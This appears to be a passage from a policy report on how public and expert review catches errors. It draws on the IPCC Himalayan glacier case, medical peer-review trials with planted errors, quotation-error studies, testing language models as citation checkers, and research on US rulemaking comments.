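The three processes differ in how far a reader can follow an objection about evidence.

| | Texts to compare | Where objections are visible | What readers can learn about the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1 | Two complete drafts, but no final version | The public docket and commenters' own websites | A general list of changes, with no replies to individual comments |
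| UN advisory body | An interim and a final report | Submissions that respondents published themselves | Totals for participation, and whatever a comparison of the two reports reveals |
| UN scientific panel | One preliminary report | Articles by critics after publication | Nothing until the Panel revises a passage or replies |

Readers can inspect NIST's process most closely because they can see the request to acknowledge the limits of testing, the old wording and the new footnote. But they can trace this request only because the association got roughly what it asked for. When a text doesn't change, as with the objectives that omit agents, readers can't tell a considered rejection from an oversight. A list of changes therefore gives no explanation to the people who most need one, those whose objections failed.

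Individual replies would close that gap, as they do in climate assessments, and would take a modest amount of staff time. If NIST had received 70 letters that each made ten separate points, and staff had spent ten minutes recording a decision on each point, the work would have taken about 117 hours, or three working weeks for one person. Staff must read the letters and make most of these decisions anyway, so much of the extra work is writing down the reasons.

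## Climate assessments: the published record of comments and replies

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, requires its authors to answer every review comment in writing. It publishes the comments with the answers, so readers can see which problems reviewers pointed out and what the authors did about each one. Governments nominate authors and review drafts. The UK government named the IPCC as an inspiration for the International AI Safety Report, whose team doesn't appear to have published any comments or replies.

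### Two rounds and a reply to every comment

In the first round, experts read a complete draft of each chapter. The IPCC encourages any expert to comment on any aspect of the draft, including how the authors interpret the evidence and which studies they missed. The authors write a reply to each comment and prepare a second draft. Experts and governments comment on that draft, and the authors reply again before finishing the text.

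Some governments have opened the second round to a wider public. In May 2006 the United States announced in the Federal Register the second draft of a report on the impacts of climate change and gave people about a month to comment, according to the US Climate Change Science Program's *U.S. Government Review* (2006).

The IPCC assigns each chapter two to four review editors, who oversee the review process but don't draft the text (IPCC, 2024). The IPCC says they check that every comment has a recorded answer and that the text includes the changes the authors accepted. According to the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), they also advise authors on disputes and make sure the report reflects genuine controversies. The lead authors still have the final say over their chapter.

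Some review editors have struggled with the workload. For the 2007 report on impacts, organisers asked them to confirm that the review had followed the rules. In a letter collected in IPCC (2008), a review editor of the technical summary blamed "the mass of review comments" for missing the deadline. The letter suggests that the organisers had said they would count silence as approval.

The 2007 report on impacts was one of three main volumes of the IPCC's fourth assessment. Drafts of the whole assessment drew 90,000 comments, according to *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review of the IPCC's procedures by the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies. More than 40,000 of these were on the impacts volume and came from 1,181 experts and 41 governments, according to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report (AR4)* web page. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC*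 puts the total for the next assessment at more than 140,000 comments from about 2,000 expert reviewers.

Some of these comments suggest sources but don't identify a mistake. The IPCC's *SROCC Second Order Draft Government and Expert Review Comments* (2019) covers one chapter of a report on oceans and ice and runs to 214 pages. One reviewer sent a series of comments that contained little more than the titles of studies on Iran, and the chapter's authors pasted the same reply beside them.

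### The claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035

The Asia chapter of the 2007 report wrongly put the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" at "very high" if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The next sentence contradicted this by predicting that their area would probably shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year.

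The authors cited a 2005 report by the campaign group WWF. According to Hood (2010), a news agency report, WWF had taken the claim from a 1999 New Scientist article, which quoted the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain. Fred Pearce, the journalist who interviewed Hasnain, writes in an account reproduced by Skeptical Science that Hasnain was talking only about the central and eastern Himalayas, never repeated the prediction in a peer-reviewed journal and later called it "speculative".

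Frontline's *Himalayan blunder* instead traces the date to a 1996 report by the Russian scientist V. M. Kotlyakov, which gave the year as 2350, and says somebody transposed the digits. Both accounts may be partly right, because the two sentences in the chapter may have come from different sources.

Later research confirmed that the prediction was wrong. A 2012 article in Science, quoted in Klimazwiebel (2012), rejected it based on "simple but physically robust modeling" and described moderate ice loss over the twenty-first century as more realistic.

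#### What reviewers wrote

Six experts reviewed the section in the first round, and none of their comments was critical, according to the InterAcademy Council. The second round produced twelve expert comments on the glacier passage and the text around it. The IPCC's *Government and Expert Review of Second Order Draft* (2006) contains all twelve with the authors' replies. These five bear most directly on the evidence:

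| Reviewer | Comment | Authors' reply |
|---|---|---|
| Poh Poh Wong | Give rates of retreat from other regions to show that Himalayan glaciers are receding faster | "Revised the section" |
| David Saltz | Delete a sentence that begins with "the" and ends with "rate" | "Appropriate editing made" |
| David Saltz | "100,000? You just said it will disappear." | "Missed to clarify this one" |
| Hayley Fowler | Very large glaciers in the Karakoram are expanding, according to measurements; consult four papers | "Was unable to get hold of the suggested references" |
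| Clair Hanson | The whole section has only one reference | "More references added" |

The InterAcademy Council counts two of the twelve comments as related to the false claim: Saltz's remark about the contradiction and Fowler's about the Karakoram. Saltz's request for a deletion probably belongs with them. He asked for the deletion on lines 15 and 16 and queried the word "its" on line 16. In the draft, the prediction ended with "at the present rate" and the next sentence began with "Its", so he was most likely asking the authors to remove the prediction. They only reworded it, changing "getting warmer at the present rate" to "warming at the current rate". But Saltz gave no reason for the deletion, and he may just have found the sentence clumsy.

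Fowler gave the authors more information, referring them to four papers. One, by Hewitt, reported widespread glacier expansion in the central Karakoram in the late 1990s. Another was her own and still in press, but the authors could have emailed her for it. They promised to consider the papers for the final version, but the published passage still made no exception for the Karakoram.

Hanson's comment shows a weakness of general requests for references. The authors could satisfy her by adding any source, and the WWF report may have been one they added. If she had asked what evidence supported the year 2035, they would have had to look for a study that gave that date.

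The Indian government commented on the volume's summary for policymakers. It called the conclusion on glacier retreat "very drastic" and asked the authors to support it with a reference or delete it. The authors replied that they had removed the boxes from the summary and shortened its statements. That may have resolved the complaint about the summary, but the chapter kept the claim.

#### How the error came out

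The false claim stayed in the published report for more than two years. In December 2009, John Nielsen-Gammon described the problem in a blog post, according to RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists. The following month, the Sunday Times traced the claim to WWF and New Scientist, and the IPCC promised to investigate. By July 2010, the IPCC had admitted two errors in its 2007 report, this claim and a wrong figure for how much of the Netherlands lies below sea level, according to Insurance Journal's *Dutch Review Backs U.N. Climate Panel Report* (2010).

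Hood also reported that an expert said he had warned of the glacier mistake. None of the twelve comments contains a warning that the date was wrong, so he must have given it another way, such as in a letter or conversation. The published record includes only formal comments, so it contained no such warning for a review editor to follow up.

### Who could have stopped it

The authors' failure to act on the comments is the best-documented part of the case. They admitted that they had missed the contradiction Saltz pointed out and hadn't read Fowler's papers. The InterAcademy Council blames them for not considering the comments carefully, and the review editors for not making them do so. It also says the authors were too lax in evaluating sources outside the peer-reviewed literature.

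The reviewers also missed the error in the date, although the Council puts less weight on this. None wrote that the date was impossible or asked where it came from. If the authors had acted on Saltz's remark about the contradiction, they might have deleted the figure of 100,000 and kept the date. If they had followed Fowler's advice, they might have made an exception for the Karakoram and kept the prediction for the rest of the range. Only the requested deletion would certainly have removed the claim, if the request referred to that sentence.

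A glacier specialist might have caught the mistake, but the chapter covered the impacts of climate change in Asia more broadly, with sections on farming, health and migration as well. The Council suggests that the best reviewers may sometimes be people who wrote other chapters or volumes. The IPCC had glacier specialists working on another volume of the same assessment, on the physical science of climate change.

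The number of comments alone doesn't explain the poor replies. Experts and governments sent 671 comments on the second draft of the Asia chapter. That draft, *Asia* (Harasawa, Lal and colleagues, 2006), lists ten lead and coordinating lead authors, so each had about 67 comments to answer between August and 8 December, or roughly four a week. But they were volunteers, and they had to rewrite the chapter at the same time. The organisers wanted them to cut it by nine pages and lengthen the section on future impacts by about five.

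The organisers also wrote on the second draft that the authors "haven't properly paid attention to the review comments", and the authors replied, "Hopefully addressed this time". Some replies in the file don't match the comment beside them. When one reviewer asked the authors to delete a paragraph on coastal management, they replied that they had been able to find only one reference. They had given the same reply to the three previous comments, so they had probably copied it down one row too far.

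Reviewers had complained about the chapter's sources and balance even earlier. In the IPCC's *Expert Review of First Order Draft* (2005), Michael Brady of the Canadian Forest Service criticised its use of "grey" literature (material outside academic journals) and its focus on negative impacts. The authors replied that they would avoid such literature from before 1995 and collect copies of the rest. That rule would have allowed the 2005 WWF report. Another reviewer, Louis Lebel, thought parts of the chapter presented an "impacts story" regardless of contrary evidence, and the authors answered, "Noted with regrets."

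A reply to every comment doesn't guarantee that anyone has considered the comment properly. But without the replies, the InterAcademy Council couldn't have distinguished a mistake that nobody noticed from one that authors had reason to question. The council acknowledges that the panel's detailed record made its analysis possible.

### The Dutch audit of the regional chapters

The glacier claim and the wrong figure for the Netherlands led the Dutch environment minister to order an audit of the 2007 report's regional chapters. PBL, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, carried it out over five months under the supervision of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences. The IPCC's authors supplied information but had no part in preparing the audit, according to IISD, a research institute that covers environmental negotiations.

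The auditors investigated the scientific basis for 32 summary statements on regional impacts, which drew on eight chapters. PBL's *Assessing an IPCC assessment* concludes that the statements are well founded and that none contains a significant error. The audit also found several smaller mistakes in the IPCC report, and PBL thought the authors should have explained more clearly how they reached some of their conclusions. PBL's *Key findings of IPCC on regional climate-change impacts found to be robust* recommends that the IPCC invest more in quality control.

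An audit of 32 statements can't show that the whole report was sound. If the 32 had been a random sample of its claims, finding no serious error among them would still allow, with 95 percent confidence, for an error rate of up to

1 − 0.05^(1/32) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percent. They weren't a random sample either. They were summary conclusions, which authors and governments read more closely than a case study deep inside a chapter, where the glacier claim appeared.

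The result also depends on what counts as a significant error. The volume's summary for policymakers warned that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall by up to 50 percent by 2020. It labeled this statement "high confidence", which the IPCC defined as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. According to the InterAcademy Council, the statement rested on a small number of unpublished studies, and PBL had questioned it. If the Council is right, the confidence label was unsupported, even if the summary reproduced the 50 percent figure correctly.

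The mistake about the Netherlands came from PBL itself. The report stated that 55 percent of the country lies below sea level, but that is the share prone to flooding, including from rivers. Maarten Hajer, PBL's director, explained that somebody had merged two figures while shortening a long report and that the error "wasn't spotted," according to the Portland Press Herald.

A citation checker would probably have passed this figure, because the IPCC had taken it from the responsible Dutch agency. Detecting the error required a reader who knew Dutch geography or looked for the original data. The same difficulty arises when AI reports cite a developer's test results, since outsiders often can't get the underlying data.

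Later corrections show that smaller errors also got through. The Asia chapter gave warming in the Himalayas of Nepal as 0.09°C per year. An IPCC list of corrections gives 0.057°C for the Himalaya and assigns the higher rate to the Trans-Himalaya, a neighbouring region. The published figure was therefore more than 50% too high.

### The InterAcademy Council's recommendations

The Council judged the IPCC's process successful overall but proposed changes to many parts of it. These were the main ones for review and sources:

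- Review editors should use their full authority to make authors consider comments and reflect genuine controversies.
- Review editors should summarise the most important issues soon after comments arrive. Authors should answer those in detail, answer other comments on substance briefly and give no written reply to editorial ones.
- The IPCC should enforce its rules on unpublished and non-peer-reviewed sources, say which types are unacceptable and mark such sources in the report.
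- Authors should document that they considered a range of scientific views.

The proposal on sources would have helped most with the glacier claim, because a mark beside the WWF report would have shown readers that the date had no peer-reviewed source. The plan for shorter replies could have made matters worse, because Saltz's remark about 100,000 square kilometres reads like a complaint about wording, and a busy editor could have classed it as editorial. It would then have received no reply, and the Council would not have had the authors' admission that they had missed it.

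The Council also points out that the IPCC's review isn't truly independent, because the scientists in charge of each volume choose its review editors. It suggests a small group of experts or an international scientific body could oversee the review instead, but admits it isn't clear who would have both the standing and the capacity to do so.

The Council didn't publish a comparable record for its own report. Twelve experts reviewed the draft and two monitors checked that the authors considered the reviewers' comments, but the Council kept the draft and the review confidential "to protect the integrity of the deliberative process".

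The IPCC adopted revised procedures in November 2011 after considering the Council's review (IPCC, 2011). Its published rules include a procedure for using literature and a protocol for handling possible errors (IPCC, 2018). The panel continued to answer even minor comments, as in its 2019 replies to the Iranian references.

### How far AI reports could follow

IPCC reviews take much longer than those of the AI reports. Comments on the first draft of the Asia chapter were due on 4 November 2005 (Harasawa, Lal and colleagues, 2005, *Asia*), and replies to the second round of comments were due thirteen months later. California's working group published its final report ten weeks after comments closed. The invented rate used earlier for the International AI Safety Report was one important AI result every three months on average. At that rate, the chance of at least one in thirteen months is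 about 99 percent.

Climate authors also work with an older literature. In 2006 the organisers of the Asia chapter complained that too many of its references, about 15 percent, were from before 2000, so most were no more than six years old. Research on frontier AI goes out of date faster, so reviewers have less time to find flaws in a study before authors cite it.

AI reports, however, rely heavily on grey literature such as preprints and developers' own documents, as parts of the climate assessments do. Peer-reviewed articles made up 84 percent of references in the 2001 climate assessment's volume on physical science, but only 59 percent in the volume on impacts and 36 percent in the one on reducing emissions. AI report authors therefore need to check sources as carefully as the Asia chapter's authors should have.

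Government representatives negotiate and approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, often through the last night of the meeting. Lead authors and the scientists in charge can reject changes that contradict the underlying report. Some respondents to the InterAcademy Council's questionnaire still worried about political motives, and the Council noted that countries with large delegations can gain influence. There is no such bargaining over the International AI Safety Report because its Chair decides the wording.

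Publishing comments and replies doesn't require a long schedule or government approval of the summary. The IPCC marks its drafts and comments as confidential during the review and releases them afterwards. The International AI Safety Report could do the same. The main drawback would be that company employees would comment less candidly. The secretariat could reduce this problem by removing names from company comments, although readers would then find it harder to tell whose interests a comment served.

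## Experiments with errors planted in manuscripts

Even the climate panel's detailed record contains only what reviewers wrote down, so it doesn't show what share of the errors they missed. Researchers at medical journals have measured that share by planting known errors in manuscripts.

### Three trials at medical journals

Baxt and colleagues (1998) tested reviewers for the Annals of Emergency Medicine. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that the BMJ, a general medical journal, was about to publish and, with its authors' permission, added eight weaknesses. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, also tested BMJ reviewers. They took three published reports of randomised trials, which assign participants to groups by chance, and added 14 methodological errors to each. The reports compared ways of organising clinical work, a subject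 that doctors in any specialty could follow. The same team gave a fuller count of the errors in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008).

| Trial | Errors in each manuscript | Reviewers | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 major, 13 minor | 262 received the manuscript | About a third of the major errors |
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 weaknesses | 420 received it, 221 replied | 2 of 8 |
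| Schroter and colleagues | 9 major, 5 minor | About 600 agreed to take part | 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the 9 major errors, in the three papers |

The average reviewer thus found between a quarter and a third of the weaknesses or major errors. In a 1997 editorial, *Peer review: reform or revolution?*, the BMJ's editor, Richard Smith, reported that 16 percent of the reviewers in Godlee's trial missed all eight weaknesses and that nobody spotted more than five. About 7 percent of the reviewers in Baxt's trial recommended accepting the manuscript.

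Reviewers differed widely. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on peer review and predatory publishers, the standard deviation for Schroter's first paper was 1.9 errors around the average of 2.58. If all reviewers had been equally likely to find any given error, and had found each one independently of the others, the standard deviation could have been at most

√(9 × 0.287 × 0.713) ≈ 1.4

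where 0.287 is the average chance of finding an error. The larger spread means that some reviewers were considerably more skilled or careful than others, so it matters whom a secretariat invites.

Seniority seems to be a poor guide to review quality. Van Rooyen and colleagues presented an analysis of 286 pairs of reviews at a conference (Peer Review Congress, *1997 Abstracts*, 1997). Reviewers with training in epidemiology or statistics wrote better reviews, but academic position and the number of journals someone reviewed for made no detectable difference. Scores fell considerably between the ages of 30 and 50. These were interim results from one journal, and editors and authors scored whole reviews rather than counting errors.

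Some errors were also easier to find than others. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns people to groups. More than 60 percent of those who rejected a paper pointed it out, compared with fewer than 40 percent of those who didn't. The average across all nine major errors was only about 30 percent, so reviewers must have found some of the others much less often. Schroter and colleagues warn editors in particular about errors that concern a study's context.

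### Blinding, signing and training

Godlee's trial also tested two popular ideas for improving review. Some reviewers received the paper without its authors' names, and some had to sign their reports. The group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1 weaknesses found, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Reviewers who didn't know the authors' names found about as many weaknesses as those who did, but were less likely to recommend rejection. The result on signing is mildly encouraging for commissioned reports, because it suggests that academics would not find fewer errors if their names appeared beside their comments. It is weak evidence about company employees, who also have to consider how their employers would react.

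The low scores probably aren't a result of reviewers behaving differently in an experiment. Godlee and her co-authors had tested part of this by sending the paper to a fifth group in the journal's usual way, without mentioning an experiment, and that group's results didn't differ significantly from the others'. Schroter's reviewers, however, knew that the papers were part of a study and received no payment. Some may also have stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn a paper. A few discovered through literature searches that somebody had altered a published article, and then looked harder.

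Training helped only slightly. After reviewing the first paper, one group in Schroter's trial attended a full-day workshop, another received exercises to work through alone, and a control group got neither. On the second paper, two to three months later, the control group found an average of 2.13 major errors, the workshop group 2.96 and the self-taught group 3.14. By the third paper, about six months after that, the gap had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for earlier performance and multiple comparisons.

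Dropout also inflated the later averages. Reviewers who left after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who stayed. Much of the apparent improvement from the first paper to the second could therefore be due to weaker reviewers leaving.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback from editors, with 616 reviewers. It found no effect on the quality of reviews. A modest benefit remains possible, because the trials gave rather different results and many participants dropped out. But a secretariat that emails its reviewers a page of advice shouldn't expect them to find many more mistakes.

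### Errors that readers could see on the page

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, avoided this problem by using a published article on stem cells for heart failure that already contained dozens of contradictions. They asked 260 people in seven countries to search its tables and figures for discrepancies, defined as two statements that couldn't both be true.

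Many of the errors could be found with arithmetic alone. The article reported that 18.1 percent of a group of 200 patients had a certain condition, which is impossible because each patient accounts for half a percentage point. It also gave the change from 1546 to 1539 as −29.3 instead of −7, and it appeared to report follow-up visits by some patients who had already died or left the study.

The average participant found fewer than two of the 39 discrepancies, and 62 percent found none. Only 18 percent noticed the discrepancy that was found most often. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient with a negative score on a heart failure scale that has no negative values.

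Half the participants were medical students, and those who reported their time typically spent 20 minutes. Participants who had published research and spent at least that long still found only 11.5 percent of the errors, though expert reviewers with a free afternoon would surely do better. Many participants admitted afterwards that they had read the tables for the trial's conclusions, although the researchers had asked them to look for discrepancies. Reviewers of a policy report may likewise read for the argument even when asked to check the facts.

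One participant found 26 of the 39. The participants also found two discrepancies that Cole and colleagues had missed despite spending a long time analysing the article. This supports the argument for public comment that a large group of readers can find problems that specialists missed. But most of those readers will find nothing new, and nobody can predict which of them will.

### Sentences that misrepresent their sources

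Errors in a trial's method are quite different from the errors most likely in a commissioned report on AI, which consists largely of referenced claims about other people's work. Medical researchers have studied such claims for forty years by checking whether the cited source supports them. They call a mismatch a quotation error, even if the claim paraphrases the source, and reserve "citation error" for mistakes in the reference itself, such as a misspelt name or wrong page number.

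A major quotation error seriously misrepresents the source. In one early example, authors made a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that didn't mention the syndrome. A minor error leaves the claim roughly intact, such as writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4 percent of quotations contained an error and 11.9 percent contained a major one. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, estimated 14.5 percent for all errors. Most of the difference arose because some earlier studies had divided the number of wrong quotations by the number of references, which inflates the rate because authors often cite the same reference several times.

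The most recent estimate, from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), corrects for this. The review combined 46 studies of about 32,000 quotations and found errors in 16.9 percent, including major errors in 8.0 percent. The drop from 25.4 percent reflects the new method, which gives 17.0 percent when applied to the older 28 studies. The review found no improvement in accuracy since the 1980s.

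Most of the quotations came from peer-reviewed research articles, so these errors had survived review. Roughly one quotation in twelve was still seriously wrong after the reviewers, the editors and presumably the authors had finished working on the text. The studies can't show how many errors reviewers removed, because nobody checked the manuscripts before review.

The rate for AI reports could be quite different. The 46 studies rarely looked at review articles or grey literature, although one examined mental health policy documents. Rates also varied so much between studies that a new study could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5 to 46 percent. As a rough illustration, the California report has at least 130 references, so it would contain about 200 quotations at the medical studies' average of 1.56 per reference. At the medical error rates, about 34 of these would be wrong, 16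 of them seriously. Across the plausible range of rates, the number of wrong quotations could be anywhere from 10 to 93.

Baethge and Jergas also found that 5.3 percent of quotations were secondary, meaning that they credited a finding to a text that only repeated it from another source. The climate panel's glacier claim reached its report this way, through a campaign group's report and a magazine article. AI policy authors do the same whenever they cite another report for a study's result. A reader who checks the reference will find the claim there, correctly copied, but it may still be wrong.

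According to Baethge and Jergas, quotation errors don't necessarily come from poor scholarship. Authors may misread a source, work under time pressure, or revise a sentence and forget to update its reference. Forgetting to update references is a particular risk in commissioned reports, whose authors often revise quickly after comments arrive.

### Why extra readers keep missing the same errors

If every error had the same 30 percent chance of being noticed by any one reviewer, and reviewers worked independently, five reviewers would find 83 percent of the errors (1 − 0.7^5). Twenty-four reviewers, the number California's working group invited, would find over 99.9 percent.

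But errors aren't equally easy to find. If error *i* has a chance *pᵢ* of catching one reader's eye, then *n* independent readers find on average the following share of *m* errors:

share found = (1/*m*) × Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^*n*]

Now suppose half the errors are easy, with a 0.55 chance that a given reviewer catches each one, and half are hard, with a chance of 0.05. The average is still 0.30, so an experiment with single reviewers would give the same result as before. But a group of reviewers would catch far fewer errors than if every error had a 0.30 chance of being caught.

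| Readers | Every error at 0.30 | Half at 0.55, half at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 60% |
| 24 | over 99.9% | 85% |

In the uneven case, the first few readers find nearly all the easy errors, and later readers mostly find the same ones again. If the draft contained 100 errors, 24 readers would miss about 15, nearly all of them hard, and a 25th reader would find fewer than one of these on average. The chances are invented, but with any mixture, a group of readers finds fewer errors when the same average chance of being found varies more from error to error.

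Cole's experiment fits this pattern. The average chance that a participant would notice a given discrepancy was 4.7 percent. One discrepancy went unnoticed by all 260 participants, which would have been almost impossible if every discrepancy had been equally easy to notice.

Quotation errors mostly belong to the hard group. Suppose a draft states that 38 percent of adults trust medical advice from chatbots, but the cited survey found this only among adults who already used chatbots. The sentence is plausible and well written, and nothing else on the page contradicts it. However expert the readers are, they can't see the mistake until they open the survey. The chance of finding such an error is therefore a product:

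P(find) = P(open the source) × P(notice the mismatch, given open)

A reader who opens one source in fifteen and notices three-quarters of the mismatches in those has a 5 percent chance of finding a particular error. At that rate, it would take 59 independent readers to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. One person who opens every source and notices 90 percent of the mismatches would find more of these errors than 24 ordinary reviewers, who would together find 71 percent. Reviewers also tend to open the same few sources, usually those behind the most surprising claims, so they aren't independent.

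The glacier passage contained both kinds of error. Any reader could see from the text alone that its two predictions contradicted each other, but only people who traced the date to its source or already knew a lot about glaciers could see the problem with it.

Baethge and Jergas recommend that editors, reviewers and readers all do spot checks. If 8 percent of quotations contain a major error, a random sample of 36 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Checking the sample takes six hours at ten minutes per quotation. A spot check corrects only the errors in the sample, but if it finds two or three major ones, the authors know to check every quotation before publication.

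### Language models as checkers

Opening hundreds of sources and comparing each with the sentence that cites it is tedious, and language models could do much of this work. Baethge and Jergas suggest that editors and reviewers consider using AI to check references, but they remain sceptical. People who rely on AI uncritically to search the literature and write may add new quotation errors, and a model trained on published articles may repeat a common misquotation as fact.

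Recall is the share of real errors that a checker flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct sentences that it flags. A test that reports only recall is of little use, because a checker that flagged every sentence would have 100 percent recall.

Even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms, because most quotations are correct. Take a report with 1,000 quotations, of which 80 contain a major error, and a checker with invented values of 70 percent for recall and 10 percent for false alarms:

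- It flags 56 of the 80 errors and misses 24.
- It also flags 92 of the 920 quotations without a major error.
- Somebody must look at 148 flagged quotations, of which 38 percent are really wrong.

Checking the flags at ten minutes each takes about 25 hours, compared with 167 hours for checking all 1,000 by hand, which is a large saving for a small secretariat. If the false alarm rate were 30 percent, there would be 332 flags, and only about one in six would be right. Checking them would still take only a third as long as checking everything, but a tired checker might start to dismiss flags without opening the source.

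Published scores for language models go out of date quickly, and a score on medical abstracts may not apply to hundred-page AI policy documents. A secretariat could test its own model with the method the medical journals used. It could copy the draft, change 40 sentences so that they no longer match their sources, and count how many the model flags. If the model flags 30, its recall is 75 percent, with a confidence interval of roughly 60 to 86 percent. The secretariat could give the same copy to a human checker for comparison. It would have to keep the altered copy separate from the real draft.

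The planted sentences would need to resemble real mistakes. Swapping 38 percent for 83 percent is easy to do and to detect, but a dropped condition, such as "among people who already used chatbots", is harder to find and probably more common. The model also needs the full text of each source. Publishers charge for many articles, and a model that has only the abstract may wrongly approve a sentence or raise a false alarm.

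Running the same model twice adds less than it may seem, because it will probably miss many of the same errors both times. Likewise, if twenty outside reviewers paste the draft into the same chatbot, the authors get closer to one extra opinion than to twenty.

### From a journal paper to an AI report

The trials tested people reading a single research paper, mostly alone and in medicine. The low detection rate should carry over to commissioned reports, since their reviewers are also busy volunteers, but it probably won't be exactly 30 percent.

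The detection rate in these experiments is probably too high an estimate for policy reports, which are longer. According to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, reviewers in Schroter's trial spent just under two hours on a paper. A volunteer who gave California's 52-page final report the same time would have about two minutes per page.

Other differences may make 30 percent too low an estimate for commissioned reports. A journal reviewer can recommend rejection after finding three serious flaws and stop looking. Commissioned reports are nearly always published, so their reviewers have more reason to list everything they notice. Journal editors also rarely send out papers as bad as Schroter's test papers, and a reviewer may find a mistake more easily when it is the only one in a draft than when there are eight others.

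None of the trials included stakeholders. A company knows its own safety policy, so it can easily spot a false sentence about that policy that most readers would miss. In the example with 100 errors, suppose that ten of the hard ones concern one company, which would notice 80 percent of them. After 24 ordinary reviewers, about three of those ten would remain. The company would find 2.3 of them on average, while another ordinary reviewer would find about 0.7 of all the remaining errors. This is a good argument for stakeholder review as a source of corrections, provided that authors ask each organisation about the passages it knows best and that organisations report the mistakes they notice even when those mistakes favour them.

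The trials also counted only the errors reviewers noticed, and authors sometimes ignore an error even after a reviewer has reported it. Purcell and Davidoff, whose results also appear in the Peer Review Congress abstracts, compared seven submitted medical papers with the published versions and found 206 substantive changes made through peer review and editing. Nearly half added missing information and almost a third removed unnecessary material, but only 14 (6.8 percent) corrected inaccuracies. Seven papers are a small sample, but the proportions resemble those in California's list of changes, most of which added a point or altered the emphasis.

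Smith describes an early trial that was closer to public comment. The Medical Journal of Australia put some accepted papers online with the reviewers' comments, about two months before print publication, and invited anyone to respond. Authors could then revise their papers. Smith reports that editors, reviewers, contributors and readers all liked the arrangement, but it led to few changes. The papers had already passed peer review, as California's draft had passed its own expert review before the public saw it, so most of the remaining errors may have been hard to find. But the journal hadn't planted any errors, so nobody could tell whether the papers were sound or the commenters had missed errors.

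## Statistical studies of whose comments change a text

The experiments at medical journals measured how many errors reviewers notice, while research on American rulemaking examines a later step, whether comments change the text. Federal agencies write detailed regulations under the laws Congress passes, and researchers can use the agencies' public files to compare a proposed rule, the comments on it and the final rule, often for dozens of rules at once.

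An agency must publish a notice of the proposed rule and invite and consider comments from anyone interested before it issues a final rule, as *Administrative Conference & Empirical Research* (2015) explains. It answers the significant comments in a preamble to the final rule. Anyone who may want to challenge the rule in court has to raise the objection during the comment period.

Minovi (2025), in *Access Denied*, found that six science agencies skipped the comment period for 182 (about 30 percent) of the roughly 600 final rules they issued in the first six months of the current Trump administration.

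### Who writes, and whose requests succeed

In 1998 Marissa Golden compared comments with final rules at three agencies. Businesses took part far more than ordinary citizens, but she found no clear bias in their favour. Yackee and Yackee (2006) used a larger sample in *A Bias Towards Business?*, but found that only business comments influenced final rules. Business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments.

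Cuéllar (2005), in *Rethinking Regulatory Democracy*, studied rules on financial privacy, nuclear regulation and campaign finance. He later co-led California's AI report with two others. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, examined nearly every rule the EPA had issued to limit toxic air pollution from major industrial sources. Carpenter (2022) describes a much larger dataset of rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis.

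| Study | Material | Who wrote | Whose requests succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yackee and Yackee | Over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments, 1994 to 2001 | Business sent over 57 percent, public interest groups 6 percent | Those of business |
| Cuéllar | Three rulemakings, thousands of comments | Members of the public sent a substantial share on some rules | Sophisticated comments did better, whoever sent them |
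| Wagner and colleagues | 90 EPA rules | Industry sent 81 percent, public interest groups 4 percent | 83 percent of significant changes weakened the rule |
| Carpenter | Over 260,000 comments, over 6,000 organisations | Wealthier organisations took part more | Those of wealthier organisations |

The last entry in the table comes from The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen*, an account of the findings by Carpenter and his co-authors. Studies of financial rules disagree on whether an organisation's resources help it get changes. In 2020, Steven Rashin examined thousands of comments on Securities and Exchange Commission rules and found no link between the two.

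In *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, Yackee (2006) analysed 40 rules and 1,444 comments from interest groups and found that attention from Congress limited the groups' influence.

Commenters on the EPA rules raised an average of 22 significant issues per rule, and EPA made changes in response to 13 of them. That is a high rate, although Wagner and colleagues couldn't reliably tell large changes from small ones. EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

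### How researchers code influence

Wagner's team gave law students the preambles in which EPA described the significant comments and its responses. For each comment, the students recorded whether EPA had agreed or declined to weaken the rule, or agreed or declined to strengthen it. They could also record that they couldn't tell. Dropping a requirement counted as weakening the rule, and adding one counted as strengthening it.

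The preambles seldom named the commenter. Wagner and colleagues therefore assumed that changes weakening a rule came from industry and changes strengthening it came from public interest groups. The assumption is reasonable on average, but it must be wrong in some cases, since a company that already owns the cleanest equipment may want stricter limits for its competitors.

Wagner and colleagues report that agreement among the students fell well below their benchmark of 0.75 for several measures, and was as low as 0.36 for the changes credited to public interest groups. They attribute this partly to the small numbers involved. Their finding that industry got more changes is more reliable than the exact percentages.

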